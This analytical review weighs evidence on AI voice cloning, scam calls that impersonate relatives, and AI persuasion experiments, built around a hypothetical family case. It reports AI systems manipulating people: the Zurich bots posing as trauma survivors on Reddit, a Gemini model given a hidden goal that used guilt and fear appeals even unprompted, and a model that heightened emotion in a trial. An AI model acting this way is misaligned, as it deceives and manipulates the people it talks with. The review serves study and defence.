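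Celebrities are a poor substitute for relatives, since people know them mainly through recordings. For *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other personally. They had 47 of these people rate recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rate the same voices. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the real recordings, while friends found them less trustworthy or about the same. The more a clone sounded like the friend, the higher people rated it. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning systems may shift accents and speaking styles towards a norm that strangers like. If so, a mother with a strong regional accent might be harder to clone convincingly, at least for someone who knows her. However,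 a slightly lower trust rating doesn't show that the listener realised the voice was fake.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, tested 17 Mandarin speakers with the voices of two acquaintances and two strangers. Knowing the voice did not significantly affect how accurately participants judged whether two clips came from the same person. They answered about a tenth of a second faster for acquaintances and rated the clips in each pair as less alike, which may mean they were listening to finer details. The study was a small pilot and used a system designed for singing.

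People might also react differently to a frightened voice if they know it. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026) reports a test in which listeners identified the emotion in cloned Mandarin speech. They responded more slowly to fear in a familiar voice than in a stranger's, but there was no such difference for other emotions. Perhaps people compare a friend's frightened voice with their memory of how that friend normally sounds. The test doesn't show whether the delay would make Ruth suspicious of a frightened call from her mother.

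Friends seem to notice something about clones of each other's voices, but none of these experiments measured how often a parent or child would reject a clone of the other's voice. McVean plans to test friends and relatives next. Until someone does, Ruth would be unwise to assume that knowing her mother's voice protects her.

### What people did when the phone rang

All of these volunteers were concentrating on the voice. Barrington and colleagues think people on real calls may pay less attention to it and so be easier to fool. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that most listening tests use short, neutral clips without context.

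*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a study that came much closer to a real deception. It involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. The researchers cloned volunteers' voices and staged scam calls to people who knew them, making each call appear to come from a number the recipient trusted. They report that the cloned voice and familiar number together were highly persuasive in getting recipients to do what the caller asked. Both the recipients and the people whose voices were cloned thought such calls would work especially well in a family emergency, such as a grandchild's arrest or a car accident. The only immediate defence they could think of was a codeword.

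The study shows that such a call can work on people who know the imitated person, but not how often. The researchers used thematic analysis, which sorts what participants say into recurring themes and doesn't produce a success rate. Seven pairs would also be too few to estimate one precisely. If all seven recipients had complied, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 100%, and if five had complied, from 29% to 96%. People who volunteer for a study with a relative may also be unusually close or trusting. Because the calls combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, nobody can tell which of them persuaded the recipients.

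The best quantitative comparison is an older experiment that used no cloned voices. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues made automated calls to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University in 2017. The staff did not know they were in a study. They heard a recorded message with a reason to act at once and a request to key in the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. The researchers recorded only whether people pressed any digits. They counted those who did as "possibly tricked" unless they later said the call hadn't convinced them.

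Each version of the call went to 300 phones:

| Supposed caller and story | What differed | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Washington number, synthetic male voice | 0.67% |
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Local number | 2.00% |
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Toll-free number | 4.00% |
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Synthetic female voice | 3.33% |
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Human voice, American accent | 2.00% |
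| Tax authority, lawsuit | Human voice, Indian accent | 1.00% |
| Tax authority, unclaimed money | Washington number, synthetic male voice | 0.33% |
| University office, bonus | Local number, no name on screen | 6.00% |
| University office, payroll problem | Local number, no name on screen | 7.00% |
| University office, payroll problem | Local number, office's name on screen | 10.33% |

These rates are low partly because the vast majority of the calls went to voicemail. In the most successful version, only 60 of the 300 recipients continued past the first message, and 35 of those 60 entered digits.

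### The number, the voice and the story

Tu and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that a forged caller ID had a significant effect. The university added a plausible office name to its internal directory so that the name appeared on the recipient's screen. For legal and ethical reasons, the study never forged a number that anyone knew. With the name, 31 of 300 people were possibly tricked, compared with 21 of 300 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147).

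The name may still have had an effect. The results are compatible with anything from a slight drop to an increase of nearly eight percentage points, and it would take about 1,100 people per group to detect a difference of this size reliably. The name also belonged to an office that didn't exist, so nobody had any reason to trust it. Seeing "Mum" on her phone would probably influence Ruth far more, because she would be more likely to answer and would expect her mother's voice before she heard anything. Three of the recipients who found the university calls convincing gave the caller ID as a reason, wrongly believing it was the university's own.

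The supposed caller and the story made the clearest difference. With no name on the screen, calls claiming to come from a university office possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, compared with 3 of 600 for calls claiming to come from the tax authority and showing a Washington number. The university calls came from a local number, which might have helped, but the tax authority calls from a local number tricked only 2%. Many staff already knew that the tax authority doesn't make such calls. Their employer, though, might well ring about a payroll problem, just as Ruth's mother might well mention Danny's visits.

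The effect of the voice is harder to assess. A human recording possibly tricked six people and a synthetic voice two, again a difference that could be chance. Both voices belonged to strangers, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of sounding like someone the recipient knows. Tu and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which 50 employees got calls from female colleagues they knew, who tried to obtain their online banking passwords. 32% of the employees gave them away. The callers were who they claimed to be, so this gives a rough idea of what a perfect clone of a colleague might achieve. It can't be compared directly with the 10.33%, because these callers could hold a conversation, whereas the earlier figure came from recorded messages.

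A clone's main effect may be to make the voice nearly useless as evidence. Suppose the name on the screen makes Ruth 95% sure that her mother is calling, and she recognises voices only as well as Tang and Groh's listeners did. If impostors had to use their own voices, she should become 98% sure if the caller sounded right and 89% sure if the caller sounded wrong. If impostors use clones, those figures become 96% and 93%, so she learns little by listening. Ruth should do better than those listeners, who compared two short clips of someone they mostly didn't know, though nobody has measured how much better. Either way, a convincing clone leaves her relying more on the phone number and on what the caller says.

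There is only weak evidence that an emergency might help a caller by frightening the listener. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, threats possibly tricked 23 of 600 people and promises of money 19, which is no real difference. Erscoi and Kinnunen tried to influence listeners' emotions beforehand and found no overall effect on how well they detected artificial speech. Neither experiment was nearly as frightening as hearing that one's mother has been in a car crash, as in the frauds that families have reported.

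An emergency could also get someone to act without making the voice any more believable. It gives the caller an excuse for sounding strange and leaves less time to check. It also makes wrongly ignoring the call more serious. If Ruth thought there was only an even chance that the caller was her mother, she might still drive to the hospital, because staying at home would be unforgivable if the call were real. A researcher could then infer very little from her decision about whether the voice had fooled her.

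An accusation against Danny has no such deadline, so Ruth could think about it overnight, ring her mother back or ask Danny himself. None of the staged calls tested a claim like that. The callers asked for something to be done on the spot, and nobody measured whether a cloned voice had changed what the people called believed about anyone else.

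## Experiments on AI persuasion and personalisation

Experiments that do measure changes in belief are much larger than the staged calls, but they usually use a chatbot that doesn't impersonate a particular person. They give an idea of how persuasive an AI system is without impersonation.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied what makes conversational AI persuasive by having 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

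A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points, while models told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.60. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to deceive Ruth could run a model of that size at home, without any company's safeguards.

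Telling models to use facts made them most persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. A model told to make facts up was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones, so the false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared how well AI chatbots and campaign advertisements change people's minds. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues. They measured the share of people who took the model's side, so an effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in every 100 did so. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign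 video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 points for chatbots and 5.9 for a video, though the video figure comes from an earlier study and was adjusted to match their participants.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so the chatbots had more time to make their case. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions only straight after the chat, so they don't know how long the effects lasted. They found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts, which helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In the second experiment, a model only once refused to argue its side.

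### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* uses 18,978 conversations to compare AI with human persuaders. The humans ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

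| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth or so of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made about 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results could be due to chance. No individual human's estimated result was higher than the AI's average.

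AI systems can already persuade strangers in text better than experts can. Their advantage seems to come from how much they write. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it performed the same as the coached debaters. Under these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Because speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment can't show which matters most.

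To pass as Ruth's 84-year-old mother, an AI would have to write like her. She doesn't answer texts within a second with 294 words, so the AI would have to give up most of what made it better than a good human debater. It would gain her mother's credibility, but none of these experiments measured how much more persuasive that would make it. According to the study's discussion, AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, so an AI arguing openly against Ruth's real mother might lose.

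The limits on speed and length did make people rate the AI as more human. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A sender who wants Ruth to distrust Danny until Christmas therefore can't rely on one persuasive conversation in the spring.

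The last experiment measured actions. After chatting with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller step than calling a solicitor about one's brother. The paper cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were worse at getting people to act.

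### What personal data adds

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

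GPT-4 with this personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent without it. Participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than those who debated a human. Reports often convert this to 64.4% (1.812 divided by 2.812). If one person debates GPT-4 with the data, another debates a human without it, and one is persuaded more than the other, the more persuaded person will be the one who debated GPT-4 about 64% of the time. The figure is not the share of people who changed their minds. On the five-point agreement scale, GPT-4's average advantage was about a third of a point. Without personal data, its lead over humans could have been chance, and humans who had the data did no better than those who didn't.

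The effect of personal data is the difference between GPT-4's results with it and without it. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues said in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. They now estimate that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data can out-argue ordinary people, but it doesn't establish that the personal data was the reason.

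Other experiments have found little or no benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about each reader and had it write a 200-word message on one of four issues. These messages moved opinions by 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 for a generic message, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one.

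The *Science* study tried three more elaborate methods of personalisation. In the first, the model saw the person's initial score and their written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine background facts. In the third, the model that chose between draft replies used all of this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. This is probably a real benefit, but only about a fifth of what the instruction to use facts added.

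Several differences between the studies help explain why they seem to disagree:

- **Size.** Salvi and colleagues held only 50 debates in each of their 12 conditions. Their range is so wide that it is compatible with both a tiny benefit and a very large one, so it doesn't really conflict with the result from *Science*.
- **The comparison.** Personalisation looks better against a message tailored to the wrong person than against a good generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, wrongly tailored messages moved people only 3.12 points. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, also found that wrongly personalised messages did worst. Correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in its second study but not in its first.
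- **The outcome.** People may find a tailored message more persuasive without changing their minds any further. Hackenburg and Margetts' readers were slightly more likely to say that tailored messages would suit people like themselves, yet those messages had no greater effect.
- **The data.** Someone's age and party may say little about which argument will move them. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have the wrong idea of what a group believes, or may treat everyone in it as a stereotype.

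*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a more promising kind of personalisation. In one study, GPT-4 discussed each participant's own conspiracy theory with them. Belief in the theories fell by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later. The survey argues that it would be more useful to know which kinds of personalisation help, and by how much, than whether personalisation works at all, because a persuader can always ignore extra information.

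In a conversation, a model with no personal data can still tailor its arguments, because the other person keeps saying what they think. If Ruth replied that Danny would never steal, any competent model would answer that point. This may be why extra data adds so little persuasive power in a chat. Reviewers can't yet settle the matter by combining studies, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

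None of these models received anything like the old messages between Ruth and her mother. Knowing Ruth's age, gender and politics might not help a sender much, but knowing that Danny borrowed money in 2019 and was slow to pay it back could help a great deal. The experiments were also about public policy, on which strangers can have good arguments, whereas hardly anyone outside the family knows anything useful about Danny. The figure of 0.43 points therefore can't be applied to a message about him.

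Personalisation might also matter more over time. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated conversations than on personal data. Personalisation did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. Asking an AI for advice could also change how willing they said they were to ask other people.

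These participants knew they were talking to a machine, so a sender could exploit such a relationship without impersonating anyone. During a pilot, the researchers noticed the model heightening the emotion in some conversations and rewrote its instructions to stop this, but a sender with other aims might leave that behaviour in.

### From averages to one person

A small average effect can change many minds in a large audience while giving the sender very little control over any one person. Suppose a million people's opinions on an issue are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, with about 10,000 people for every point. An AI chats with all of them, and each person's opinion shifts by the average amount in the comparison with expert persuaders.

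Straight after the chat, a shift of 12.9 points takes 129,000 people across the midpoint. Once the effect has shrunk to 1.9 points, 19,000 are still on the other side. The 0.43 points from personalisation would move another 4,300 people at first. Real opinions aren't spread so evenly, and people don't all move by the same amount. But numbers of this size could decide a close election, and the campaign wouldn't need to know which people had changed sides.

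Ruth's deceiver has to persuade one particular person. Suppose Ruth rates her belief that Danny is a thief at 10 on the same scale. The average conversation would raise it to about 23, and by the following year it would fall back to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed with it by 26.5 points. That would raise Ruth's belief only to 36.5, so she would still think Danny was probably innocent.

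Ruth might be more persuadable than average. An average shift of 1.9 points could mean that everybody moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way. But a sender can't easily tell in advance how persuadable she is. If 2% of people are won over completely, Ruth has about a 2% chance of being one of them. Sending her the same argument fifty times won't make success likely, because whatever made her reject it the first time probably still applies.

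In the earlier worked example, one message, probably from her mother, raised Ruth's belief from 0.10 to 0.66. The comparison is rough, since that example used invented probabilities and agreeing with a policy isn't the same as believing a theft happened. But it suggests that a sender who wants to control one person's beliefs would gain more from using the right identity than from making better arguments.

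### Changing who seems to be speaking

The simplest way to test the effect of identity is to keep a message the same and change its stated author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

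The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made them about one point less persuasive than the human label, and almost exactly as persuasive as no label. Both differences could be due to chance. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so missed labels don't explain the small differences. In this setting, the AI label plausibly reduced persuasion by at most about 2.9 points compared with the human label, which rules out a large penalty. Older people responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

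So it would be unwise to rely on a label to protect people from a persuasive argument, whatever the law requires. But the result is weaker evidence about labels on impersonations. Both labels described the author as an expert, and the readers had no relationship with either author. The messages also relied on evidence and logic, which may convince people whoever wrote them, and Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken personal, human-sounding messages more. A reliable AI label on the message to Ruth should also matter more, because she would believe the message mainly because it seemed to come from her mother. Hovland and Weiss's students did respond to an article's apparent source, at least at first.

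Believing that an opponent is an AI doesn't always make people harder to persuade. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three quarters of those who faced GPT-4 guessed correctly that it was an AI. Participants who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who thought they were debating a human. Perhaps it is less embarrassing to lose an argument to a computer, or perhaps people took unusually good arguments as a sign that their opponent was an AI. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

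Researchers at the University of Zurich gave AI accounts false human backgrounds. In late 2024 and early 2025, they secretly ran the accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, including some that claimed to come from a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

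The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. People had discussed painful subjects with an AI posing as someone who had lived through them, and the researchers had profiled some of these people without asking. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. After the outcry, they decided not to publish.

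The draft doesn't show how much the false backgrounds helped, because the researchers didn't randomly assign them to comments. An AI comment that began "as a trauma counsellor" may have succeeded because of that claim, because of the argument that followed, or because the AI could write a polished reply to anyone. The backgrounds also belonged to invented people, so the AI wasn't impersonating real people.

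A marketing study came closer to testing a familiar identity, because it examined voices that resemble the listener's own. Kimberly Hyun of the University of Cincinnati, who co-authored the study, explains in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that people find such voices more persuasive. Her team compared the voices of entrepreneurs and investors on the TV show *Shark Tank*, studied pitches on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and ran experiments with AI voices. The effect of a similar timbre remained after they accounted for gender and vocal pitch. Hyun thinks that a familiar voice feels safe, and that similarity matters most when people have little else to judge a speaker by.

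The AI voices in the experiments were similar but not identical to the participants' own, and Hyun suspects that a closer match might seem creepy. No participant heard a voice presented as someone they knew. The study suggests that a voice can influence people even when they don't recognise it as anyone's, which is a different process from believing that one's mother is on the phone. This is a guess, but the two processes could work together, since many daughters sound like their mothers.

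### The experiment that is missing

None of the imitation or persuasion experiments tested the central step in the argument, which is whether a convincing imitation of a relative can change a person's beliefs. The staged scam calls to relatives and friends came closest, but they measured whether people did what the caller asked.

An argument might work much better in a mother's voice than in a stranger's, so multiplying a pass rate from an imitation study by an effect from a persuasion study wouldn't reliably estimate how much an AI posing as a relative could change someone's beliefs.

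Researchers could test this directly without cruelty by picking a harmless claim, such as that a cousin had sold her car. Volunteers would receive it from their real mother, from an AI imitation of her or from an unknown number, and researchers would measure their belief before, straight after and a month later. Comparing the imitation with the unknown number would show how much the borrowed identity added, and comparing it with the real mother would show how much the copy's flaws weakened the effect. The volunteers would have to agree in advance that they might receive a false message at some point, which would make them more suspicious than Ruth. Even a clear result about a cousin's car might not apply to an accusation against a brother.

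### How developers test for manipulation

AI companies disagree on how much of a priority it is to measure persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tracks, and said it would handle the problem in other ways, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent document.

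*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues, describes the tests that Google DeepMind used for its Gemini 3 Pro model. Over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India took part. They discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read information cards that also favoured one side. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same goal but didn't mention manipulation, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

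The researchers measured the model's behaviour separately from its effect on people. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning others, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. So a model with a goal may use some manipulation without being told to.

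Both versions changed more beliefs about policy and investments than the cards did. The results on health were mixed. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards.

Effects on action were less consistent. Participants had two chances to act in each of the three areas, and the model made a detectable difference in only two of these six tests. It led more people to sign petitions and to stake bonus money on their investment plan.

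Telling the model to manipulate people mostly didn't make it more effective. The two versions didn't differ significantly on policy, and more frequent manipulation was not consistently associated with more changed minds. A developer that only counted manipulative phrases could therefore miss a very persuasive model. Results also differed between India and the other two countries, so a test in one place may not predict results elsewhere.

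The tests would still miss much of what worries people about a case like Ruth's. Each participant had one conversation, the model didn't pose as anyone they knew, and impersonation isn't among the eight techniques. The message about Danny might count as maligning him, but a calmer version that only listed three withdrawals and three visits might not count as any of the eight, even though the supposed sender didn't write it.

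## Fraud records, surveys and case reports

Criminals posed as relatives in trouble long before they had AI. The people they call don't suspect that they might be part of a test, so records of these frauds can show how impersonation works in ordinary life. The records show that people pay, but they record the money lost rather than what the victims believed, and they rarely establish whether a computer produced the voice.

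### Official counts of family-emergency fraud

CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) summarises a November 2026 warning in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, described how these scams usually work. The caller claims to be a grandchild who needs money at once for bail or a car repair, and asks the grandparent to keep the call secret and pay by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. Some callers first use social media to find out where family members live, and some clone the grandchild's voice. The secrecy may matter as much as the voice, because one call to the real grandchild would end the fraud.

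The FTC publishes totals for imposter scams of every kind, including those that impersonate banks and government agencies. Scams that impersonate relatives are a small part of these. Pranshu Verma reported in The Washington Post in 2023 that the agency had received over 36,000 complaints in 2022 about people posing as friends or family. The FBI counts internet crime separately, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts grandparent scams in the same category as romance fraud. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out that the two agencies' data overlap, so adding their figures would count some losses twice.

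| Category | Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: all imposter scams | 2025 | about 1 million | $3.5 billion |
| FTC: fake friends and family, by phone only | 2022 | over 5,100 | over $11 million |
| FBI: confidence and romance fraud | 2025 | 23,159 | $929.3 million |
| FBI: confidence and romance complaints that mention AI | 2025 | 626 | $19.0 million |
| FBI: "distress" scams by supposed relatives or friends | 2025 | not given | over $5 million |

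Most people who complain about imposters have seen through them. According to Quartz (2026), roughly four in five of the million people who complained reported no loss, and the median loss among the rest was $700.

The FBI's "AI related" label means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI. It could include someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot", but it would miss a grandmother who never suspected that the voice she heard was cloned. Across all crimes, 22,364 complaints had the label in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but 71% of that money was lost to investment scams. It is unclear whether the $5 million for distress scams covers all of them or only those that involved AI. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so it might count a fake kidnapping of someone's daughter as extortion rather than as a distress scam.

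Much of this fraud needs no AI. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission reported that over 1,150 people fell for "Hi Mum" scams in the first seven months of 2022, losing A$2.6 million. The sender texts from an unknown number, claims to be a son or daughter with a new phone, and soon asks for help with a bill. The first message can go to thousands of people because it contains nothing personal. It imitates a child poorly, but it only has to reach a few parents whose children could have lost a phone.

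In Canada, reported losses to emergency scams rose from C$2.4 million in 2021 to C$9.2 million in 2022, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. Most of that rise came before convincing voice-cloning tools were cheap and easy to use, so rising losses alone aren't evidence of AI. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that had allegedly taken more than $21 million in about three years. The prosecutors described callers around Montreal who posed as grandchildren under arrest after a car crash, with accomplices who played lawyers. The scam they described doesn't require a cloned voice. This one group allegedly took about $7 million a year, more than the FBI's figure for distress scams in 2025, which suggests that official counts miss a great deal.

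The FTC (2025) has tried to estimate how much fraud goes unreported. In one study it cites, only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies. Another study used the records of nine companies that the FTC had taken to court. The share of customers who had complained was 2.0% where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% where it was higher.

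People reported losing $12.8 billion to frauds of all kinds in 2024. If those two rates apply to everyone, the true total was $195.9 billion. If everybody who lost $10,000 or more reported it, the total was only $31.3 billion. So the real losses could be about 2.4 to 15 times the reported ones, a range that is wide mainly because nobody knows how often people report very large losses. Multiplying the FBI's $5 million by the same factors gives $12 million to $77 million. This estimate is very rough, since shame may keep more people from reporting a fake grandchild than a fake shop. But even the higher figure is much smaller than the $632 million people reported losing to investment scams that mentioned AI.

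### Why surveys find more

Surveys can reach victims who never reported a scam. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, an anti-scam non-profit. It estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, over four times what people reported to the FTC. AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams in the survey, while 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI mentioned AI.

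Respondents can only say whether they think AI was involved. Arshad notes that the 12% may be too low because victims don't always realise that it was. It could also be too high, since it is less embarrassing to say that scammers cloned a daughter's voice than to admit mistaking a stranger's voice for hers. The figure covers all scams, so it can't be used to estimate how many people have been deceived by a fake relative.

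Companies that sell fraud protection or run campaigns against fraud have commissioned surveys that found much higher rates. McAfee, which makes security software, surveyed 7,054 adults in seven countries in 2023. A quarter said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam, and 10% said they had experienced one themselves. Of the victims, 77% said they had lost money. Starling, a British online bank, commissioned a survey of about 3,000 UK adults in 2024 to launch a campaign for family "safe phrases". Of those adults, 28% said that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year.

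These figures are hard to believe. Starling's 28% would be about 15 million people in one year. If 10% of American adults had been targets by 2023 and 77% of them had lost money, that would be about 20 million people, more than Gallup's estimate for scams of every kind in 2025. McAfee's 77% is also much higher than the share in the FTC's complaints about imposters, where about one in five people had lost money.

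The companies could have got these results honestly. A question about attempts produces a higher rate than one about losses, and a question about "someone you know" can count a single call many times. If a woman gets a strange call and tells four friends, all five can truthfully answer yes. Few people who hang up on a suspicious caller can know whether the voice was a clone, a recording or a person with a bad accent. Still, both companies had a reason to publicise the problem and little reason to ask the extra questions that would have lowered the figures.

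### A kidnapping call and a presidential robocall

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. According to Arshad, a man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played a voice that sobbed, apologised and said it loved her. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house at once. She followed his instructions for five hours, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When her daughter wasn't at the grocery store where he had promised to release her, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work all day.

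The evidence that anyone used AI is that Del Mastro recognised her daughter's voice. Arshad mentions no recording or technical analysis, and the police were still investigating. A clone would certainly have been feasible. In March 2025, Consumer Reports found that four of six popular cloning products let researchers copy a voice from public audio, with no check on consent beyond a tick box. But for years fake kidnappers used no clones and had an accomplice cry in the background. The man had told Del Mastro whose voice she was about to hear, and a few seconds of sobbing may sound similar from one woman to another.

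Whatever the voice was, it convinced her of something false about her daughter, and she acted on that belief. The belief lasted only until she made one phone call, which the man's orders seem to have been designed to delay.

Confirmation from several people can also be faked. In 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected that a message was a phishing attempt. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and he paid out HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). According to police, everyone else on the call was fake. He had mistaken one source for several, as Ruth might if she received forged messages from her mother and aunt.

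The evidence that AI was used is far better for a call that imitated President Joe Biden. Two days before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded message in his voice. It used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their votes: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, because voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. The caller ID also falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

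Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he was paid $150 to make the recording, which took him less than 20 minutes with a commercial cloning service. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, admitted commissioning it and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. US regulators fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Because both men confessed, the evidence that the voice was fake doesn't depend on listeners' judgment. But nobody measured how many voters believed the voice was Biden's, or how many of those stayed at home. Biden's easy win doesn't show that the recording had no effect, because a small drop in turnout wouldn't have changed the result.

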